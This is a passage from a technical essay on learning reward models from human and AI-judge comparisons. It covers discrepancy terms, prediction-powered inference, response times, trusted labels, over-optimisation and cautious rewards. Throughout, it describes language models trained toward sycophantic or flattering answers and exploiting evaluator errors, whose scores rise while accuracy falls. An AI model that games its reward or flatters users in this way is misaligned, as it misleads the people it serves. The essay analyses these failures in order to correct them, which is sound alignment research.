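These results show that choosing comparisons well helps, but they provide little evidence on whether the discrepancy term does. Every method that used judge labels also used the joint model, so no row shows how those methods would have performed without W · a. The evidence for the term comes from the simulation, where Du and colleagues built in the judge's error and knew its correct form.

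The figure of 18.25 for human labels alone is also a weak baseline, since it is worse than the starting estimate. This is probably because the update had no penalty to stabilise it and sometimes used as few as 32 labels. The budgets also leave out 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which Du and colleagues used to learn the features in X and W. The reference reward for calculating regret came from the human labels in this set, so a low regret means that a method came close to the reward obtained from thousands of human labels. The experiment doesn't show that a designer could do without those labels, although one large set might be reused for many later rounds with the same judge.

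### When the discrepancy features are wrong

If the features in W are badly learned, selecting comparisons by I_eff can do more harm than good. The method favours comparisons for which, according to W, the reward and the judge's error have clearly different effects. If W is wrong, W · a cannot reproduce the judge's error on those comparisons, and θ may absorb the rest. Du and colleagues proved that the average regret is approximately

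Φ/n + C_P/m

where n is the number of current judge labels and m is the number of earlier comparisons used to learn W. The constants Φ and C_P depend on which comparisons the designer selects. A method can have the lower Φ and still lose because its C_P is higher. Collecting more current labels reduces only the first part.

They showed the reversal in a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels. With the correct W, their method had a regret (multiplied by 960) of 0.44, against 1.16 for the matched design. When they learned W from 240 earlier comparisons, their method's regret was 1.59 higher than the matched design's. With 960 earlier comparisons the two were about equal, and with 1,920 their method's regret was 0.45 lower. The Arena experiment had at least eight times as many earlier comparisons as current judge labels, so it tested the method under favourable conditions. A designer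 who switches to a new judge has to learn W again.

### Correcting the average instead

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects for a judge's average error without modelling how its errors vary. The method averages the judge's labels over a large set of cases, then subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a smaller set that also has human labels.

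Suppose a judge prefers a new chatbot to an old one in 60 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. On another 200, the judge prefers the new one 62 per cent of the time and people prefer it 55 per cent, a difference of 7 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the first figure gives a corrected estimate of 53 per cent. If the judge and the people disagree on 15 per cent of the 200 comparisons, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The method needs no assumption about the judge's errors, but both sets of comparisons have to come from the same population.

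Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to logistic regression, which includes Bradley-Terry with a linear reward. The correction is then the average of δ · X. In the example with indifferent humans, this average was 0 for one mix of comparisons and 0.13 for another. A designer who measured the correction on the first mix and applied it to the second would subtract nothing and keep the whole error. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some changes of this kind.

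A noisy judge can make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a variant that avoids this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with the best weight its variance is never larger than with the human labels alone. In the chatbot example, the best weight is about 0.70, and it makes the estimate from 200 human labels as precise as one from 385 human labels alone.

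Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much a judge can help estimate how often a model's answers are right, given a few true scores and many scores from the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, no unbiased method can make n true scores worth more than n/(1 − ρ²). This limit applies to random samples of yes-or-no scores when nothing else is known about the judge's errors. If the model is right at least as often as the judge agrees with the true score, and the judge agrees at least half the time, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the true scores.

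A judge can often agree with the truth and still help little. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 90 per cent of the time but provides no information. A judge that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of all answers and wrongly approves another 5 per cent has the same agreement rate, but its ρ is 0.44, and it makes 1,000 true scores as informative as 1,250 would be without the judge. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They expect larger gains where judging an answer is much easier than producing it.

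The joint model can exceed these limits because it makes stronger assumptions. In the scalar example with an overlap of 0.5, 100 human labels and 1,000 judge labels are as informative as 850 human labels. Most of that gain comes from the assumption that W · a captures the judge's error everywhere. Prediction-powered inference gains less, but it doesn't use a description of the error, so a wrong description cannot bias it.

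### Other signals of the same reward

In calibration, an analyst can also separate parameters from discrepancy by measuring several responses that depend on the same parameters. Collins and colleagues list this as an established remedy. Arendt and colleagues tested it in 2012 on a simply supported beam, which rests on a support at each end. According to *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018), the improvement ranged from minimal to substantial, depending on which responses they combined. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) reports that one or two responses were enough to locate some parameters, while other parameters needed all three.

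In reward learning, the second response could be star ratings. Suppose choices and ratings each measure a reward difference plus an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even with unlimited choices, the uncertainty in the difference is still 0.5. Adding unlimited ratings reduces it to 0.35 if the two errors are independent, but not at all if they are the same. A labeller who favours agreement when choosing will probably favour it when rating too, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

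Response times are another signal, and they take almost no effort to record. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward difference r, plus random noise. If the threshold is u, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2ur, and the average response time is u · tanh(ur)/r.

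Response times are most useful when a preference is strong. With u = 1, people choose the better option 99.75 per cent of the time if r is 3 and 99.97 per cent of the time if r is 4, so it takes thousands of choices to tell the two apart. The average response times differ much more clearly, at 0.33 and 0.25. Sawarni and colleagues proved that for linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method, which combines choices with response times, avoids this.

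Response times can also correct one error in the human model. Suppose the cyclist who chooses carefully on weekdays and carelessly at weekends has a lower threshold at weekends. If each choice is coded as +1 for the better option and −1 for the other, the average choice divided by the average time is r/u, where r is the reward difference and u is the threshold. Multiplying this ratio by the log-odds of choosing the better option, 2ur, gives 2r², which doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, when r is 1 and the log-odds are 2 on weekdays and 1 at weekends, the ratios are 1 and 2. The product is 2 on both kinds of day, so both give the correct value of r. This works only if the noise in the evidence is the same on all days.

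Response times can't show whether a labeller likes agreement, because that liking would change the drift. A labeller who favours a false answer by 0.5 would make the same choices, and take as long over them, as somebody for whom that answer really is worth 0.5 more. Response times also include reading time, which increases with the length of the text. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known and show that small errors in it do little harm, but their experiments used simulated data and preferences between images.

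### Which labels deserve trust

The joint model estimates the gap between the judge's labels and human labels, not the gap between human labels and what people value. In the earlier sycophancy example, labellers added 1.5 for agreement and so favoured a false answer by 0.5. If an AI judge adds only 0.8 for agreement, it favours the correct answer by 0.2. The joint model attributes the difference of 0.7 to the judge's error and estimates a reward that favours the false answer by 0.5, which is worse than the reward the judge's uncorrected labels would have given.

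To correct human error in the same way, a designer would have to put ordinary labellers in the judge's place and find more trusted labels, most obviously from experts, for the other equation. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit also applies to crowdworkers compared with experts, so where the crowd is less accurate than the model under evaluation, crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels. Using experts also assumes that they value what users value. If doctors prefer thorough answers and patients prefer short ones, the model treats the patients' preference as a mistake.

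Informed judgments come from the same people after they have looked up the facts. The change in their choices measures the errors caused by false beliefs. Their preference for answers that agree with them would remain, and the model would count it as part of the reward.

Reflective judgments come from people who have had more time, or who have read arguments for both answers. Using these judgments as trusted labels assumes that reflection brings choices closer to people's values. But a persuasive argument can lead someone away from a sound first judgment, and if an AI model wrote the arguments, its errors may end up in the trusted labels.

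A designer can also construct comparisons whose true answer is known, like the padded copies described earlier. Xu and colleagues propose showing the judge a plain and an elaborated version of the same content. But such comparisons have to match the real bias. They found that GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated version every time when the content was equal, but that obvious filler counted against an answer. A test with padded copies would have missed the bias or given it the wrong sign.

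Labels described as ground truth sometimes come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in its main test. A model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so the test mostly measured agreement between two models.

The number of trusted labels required depends on what the designer wants to know. When opinion is almost evenly split, log-odds estimated from n labels have a standard error of about 2/√n. Measuring a bias to within a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 400 trusted labels, even if the ordinary labellers' log-odds are known exactly, and another 400 for each additional kind of comparison that may have a different bias. Deciding whether to apply a correction at all takes fewer. Xu and colleagues applied a correction only if it improved agreement with a small set of trusted labels.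 With at least ten such labels, they never accepted a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although they put the upper bound on the true rate of harmful acceptances at 6 per cent.

Trusted labels are also easiest to get for tasks whose answers can be checked, such as arithmetic or code with tests. A discrepancy measured on these tasks applies to advice about a career or a family quarrel only if labellers make the same errors on both kinds of task, and these trusted labels cannot be used to test that.

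## Optimising the reward once the discrepancy is taken out

Premise 4 is that a system trained on the estimated reward, with δ left out, serves people's values better than one trained on the uncorrected reward. Calibration gives this premise little direct support, because engineers keep δ when they make predictions. An engineer who wants to know how much work a machine will do uses the sum η + δ, which describes the real machine. In reward learning, the sum of the reward and δ describes what people will choose, including their mistakes, but the designer wants only the reward.

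The proof that predictions converge to the truth even when the parameters are wrong applies to the sum of the reward and the discrepancy δ, so in reward learning it guarantees only good predictions of labels. For example, a correct answer may be worth 1 more than a false one that agrees with the user, but the labellers who add 1.5 for agreement favour the false answer by 0.5. One fit might give the false answer a reward of −1 relative to the correct one, with a δ of 1.5, while another might give it a reward of 0.4, with a δ of 0.1. Both fits predict the labels equally well, but optimising the reward without δ trains a system to correct the user under the first fit and to agree with the user under the second.

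An engineer can also tolerate a bad split between the parameter and δ, because δ makes up for the wrong parameter, as it did in the simple machine with two observations. The work that the machine would do at x = 2 without friction corresponds to the reward, and its true value is 1.30. Discarding δ leaves the line with its estimated efficiency of 0.540, which gives 1.08. The fit that never had a discrepancy term gives 1.10, so adding the term and then removing it made the answer slightly worse.

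Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, argue that an analyst who wants physical parameters for use elsewhere need not infer δ, because δ improves predictions only within the range of the data. They instead widen the posterior directly, in the simplest case by raising the likelihood to a power w. With w = 0.1, ten measurements count as one. To choose w, they simulate data with discrepancies that the analyst finds plausible and check how often the resulting intervals cover their target. The target is still a best-fitting value, but the width of the intervals now depends on an explicit assumption about the model's faults.

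### Away from the labelled responses

Training against a reward moves a system towards responses that score higher than the ones labellers compared. A Gaussian process fitted to those comparisons gives little information about the discrepancy δ for such responses. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, the correlation between values of δ at two points is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at a distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A correction learned at one point therefore has about 1 per cent of its strength at distance 3, where δ has almost returned to its prior mean.

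An engineer predicting the machine's work at x = 20 needs to know the friction there, but a designer who has the right reward doesn't need δ at all. However, small errors in the reward also grow with distance. If the correction mistakenly leaves a weight of 0.1 on length, the error is 0.1 between two labelled answers that differ by one unit of length, but 0.5 if training makes answers five units longer.

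The fading of δ away from the data does harm when a designer keeps a proxy judge's score and subtracts the estimated error. Suppose the judge overrates every response to a request by 1.5, which is harmless because only differences between scores matter. The designer uses a trusted label to measure the error exactly at one response, then fits a zero-mean Gaussian process to it. The estimated error is 1.5 at that response, 0.91 at a distance of 1, 0.20 at a distance of 2 and 0.02 at a distance of 3. After subtraction, a response at a distance of 3 scores 1.48 more than an equally good response at the label, so training favours responses far from the label. A constant term in δ would fix this example, but not an error that changes with distance in an unknown way.

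*Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026), which applies its method to nuclear physics, makes the discrepancy depend on selected quantities computed inside the model, to reduce the risk of extrapolating. For text, δ could depend on whether a response agrees with the user. A response in an unfamiliar style may be far from all the labelled responses in an embedding but still match them in this respect. The correction then carries over, provided that labellers like agreement as much in that style as in the labelled responses.

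### Calibration outside the data

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) tested five methods on mirrors for chip-making equipment. These mirrors reflect less light after heating. They fitted each method to samples heated to at most 400 degrees, then predicted the reflectance of samples heated to between 400 and 500 degrees. The unknown parameters describe how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and how sensitive diffusion is to heat. In the table, "typical error" means root mean squared error.

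| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Kennedy-O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 0.0232 | 60% |
| Projected calibration, which targets the best-fitting value | 0.1132 | 0% |
| Decomposed discrepancy | 0.0276 | 100% |
| Decomposed discrepancy with a residual term | 0.0109 | 100% |

The orthogonal and projected methods gave concentrated posteriors for the parameters, but their intervals for the hotter samples missed many or all of the measurements. The plain Kennedy-O'Hagan posterior was nearly flat, and its intervals were wide enough to cover the measurements, but it was not very accurate.

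The decomposed methods separate the discrepancy that remains at the true parameters from the extra discrepancy that wrong parameters cause. To make the parameters identifiable, they assume that the remaining discrepancy has a known average, zero by default, over chosen input ranges. This assumption is false for the simple machine, because friction always reduces the work. Requiring a zero average for efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives an efficiency of 0.57. Requiring it only between 0.2 and 1, where friction is slight, gives 0.63, an improvement that again comes from knowing where the model is nearly right.

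Li and Xiong attribute the success of their best method to more accurate parameters. Their test on mirrors can't confirm this, because nobody knows the mirrors' true parameters. The predictions also added the remaining discrepancy to the model's output, so the test shows only that the sum extrapolated well. A reward has no equally direct test, because nobody can measure it at a response far from the data the way one can measure a mirror's reflectance.

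### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the loss of true reward that occurs when a system optimises an imperfect reward too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model, trained smaller proxy models on most of them, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

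The gold score first rose and then fell. One method of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 responses. With the best of about 22,000, d is 3 and the score is down to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve had log d in place of the second d. A penalty on divergence did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, and worked much like stopping the training early.

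The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better, so the labels had no bias towards agreement or length. Over-optimisation therefore happens even when there is no human bias for δ to absorb. A perfect discrepancy term would not fix this, because the proxy would still have errors from its limited data and size.

Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. The real share of any gain in the proxy score is then the reward's variance divided by the sum of the reward and noise variances, the same ratio a/(a + b) that split scores between reward and bias. If the reward has variance 4 and the noise has variance 1, four-fifths of every gain is real, and more optimisation always raises the true reward. The measured gold score fell, so the errors were not all of this kind. The simple Gaussian process correction could not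 prevent such a fall, because it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

Methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse. Training can still exploit many other errors after a known one is removed.

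More recent work relates the possible gain to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given request. If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ. A thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 5.4σ. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Their advice is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM), because a larger budget risks over-optimisation. These labels, too, came from the gold reward, with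 at most random noise added. A bias shared by all labellers would be a further loss that more comparisons do not repair.

The harm from a given reward error grows quickly as optimisation becomes stronger. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that an error e in the reward multiplies a response's probability by exp(k · e), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, where k is again the strength of the optimisation. Suppose 1 per cent of a system's responses flatter the user, and the reward overrates these by 1 but is otherwise the same for all responses. Training raises their share to 2.7 per cent with k = 1 and to 60 per cent with k = 5.

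So even a partial correction can be valuable. If it halves the error to 0.5, the share at k = 5 is 11 per cent. But the same formula applies to mistakes in the correction, so a δ that wrongly subtracts 0.5 from a good kind of response makes such responses much rarer under strong optimisation.

### Acting on a wider posterior

The best remaining argument for the discrepancy term is that it represents uncertainty more accurately, because it keeps some variance that no number of comparisons removes. This variance affects what the system does only if the objective depends on it. A system that maximises expected reward uses only the posterior mean, so it behaves the same under a wider posterior with the same mean.

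Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward by imagining an adversary who may shift the reward's distribution but pays for every departure from the posterior. If the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², and the adversary pays at the same rate as the policy does for leaving its starting point, the result is

μ − kσ²/2

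Another derivation they describe averages exp(k · reward) over the posterior. Rare high values dominate that average, so the resulting score, μ + kσ²/2, increases with uncertainty. A Bayesian treatment is therefore not automatically cautious.

With the simplest Gaussian process priors, the cautious formula doesn't change which response is chosen. If the prior variances are 4 for the reward and 1 for the bias, unlimited comparisons leave every response with a variance of 0.8. With k = 1, the penalty is then 0.4 for every response, so it cancels out. The designer has to measure uncertainty relative to some reference, such as a typical response from the starting model. With a length scale of 1, the penalty is then 0.31 for a response at distance 1 from the reference and 0.79 at distance 3. This penalty applies to any response unlike the reference, so a response at distance 3 that really is better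 by 0.5 loses to the reference.

A more specific prior does better. For the earlier request with 50 agreeing and 50 correcting responses, the prior that treats biases as broad and values as varied attributes 34 per cent of the gap between the groups to the reward. If unlimited comparisons show that labellers favour agreement by 0.5, the estimated reward for agreement is 0.17, with a remaining variance of 0.62. Measured against a correcting response, the cautious reward for agreement is 0.17 − 0.31 = −0.14, so a system that starts out correcting people continues to do so. Without the discrepancy term, there would be no remaining variance and the system would learn to agree. The term provides this benefit even if the data cannot determine how much of the gap is due to reward and how much to bias.

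This depends on the reference response, though. If it agrees with the user, the cautious reward for correcting the user is −0.17 − 0.31 = −0.48. The penalty lowers the reward for departing from what the system already does, so in this case it makes the sycophancy harder to remove.

The benefit also depends on the assumed size of the bias, which cannot be estimated from the comparisons. If the analyst gives the bias a prior standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the estimated reward for agreement becomes 0.43 and the remaining variance 0.14. The cautious reward is then 0.36, and even a system that starts out correcting people learns to agree. The posterior looks more precise only because the prior all but rules out a bias as large as the real one.

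### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers more often measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained differently. Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance 1.44, so with k = 1 the cautious score is 0.68. With k = 4 the formula gives −1.48, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point out this excessive penalty, which arises because the formula treats a two-peaked distribution as normal. Their exact expression never falls below the lowest score and approaches it as k grows. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in an ensemble as its objective.

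The evidence that this kind of caution helps is mixed. Hahami and colleagues offer theory without experiments, but cite work by Coste and colleagues in which cautious rules reduced the exploitation of reward errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because some errors were shared by every member. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in initial pretraining than when they differed only in final training.

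*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit when several evaluators scored a system's answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training the evaluators' combined score kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding judges has a limited effect. If J judges each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

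σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.6, five judges reduce the variance by 32 per cent, and infinitely many would reduce it by only 40 per cent. Disagreement between the judges reflects only the error they do not share. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error is not identifiable from the scores, which is the same ambiguity as between reward and δ.

They then had judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.5 per cent for the best single judge. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, raised the figure to 10.8 per cent, but this difference was well within the margin of error. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

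Reward models trained on the same sycophantic labels will all give higher rewards to responses that agree with the user, so an ensemble of them will show little uncertainty about that bias. A discrepancy term keeps this uncertainty if its prior allows for a shared bias. But the designer has to put that possibility into the prior, whereas an ensemble shows where its members differ without the designer having to anticipate it.

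The designer can also use uncertainty to choose what to label next. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. The designer would need trusted labels to reduce the uncertainty that a discrepancy term adds.

### Learning less from unexplained input

A more modest response to a wrong model is to learn less from input that the model cannot explain. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, tried this with a robot arm that carries a cup. A person pushes the arm because it is too close to their body, but the robot's reward has no feature for distance from people. The push also lowers the arm, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

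Their method asks how efficient the push was. Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The estimate of how rational the person seems is

β̂ = m / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where m is the number of joints the person can affect, seven for this arm. If the squared effort was 10 and the gentlest equivalent needed 9, β̂ is 3.5, and the person probably did mean to change that feature. If the gentlest equivalent needed only 2, β̂ is 0.44, and the person was probably after something else. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push was relevant, using pushes recorded earlier from twelve people, and changes its reward less when that probability is low.

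Twelve participants then corrected the robot in four tasks. The robot's reward included the feature they wanted to change in only two of them. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's path was significantly closer to the desired one than the path of a robot that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task as they wanted (p = 0.35) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

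The robot avoided learning something false but did not learn what the person wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up, also states that the method reduces unintended learning but does not reveal the desired behaviour. A discrepancy term that absorbs the unexplained push would have the same result, since it would leave the missing feature out of the reward.

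The method works because the robot's reward is simple and the person's effort gives a second clue to what they meant. A label comparing two texts doesn't record effort, and if labellers consistently prefer texts that agree with them, a neural reward model can fit that preference so well that every label would seem explained.
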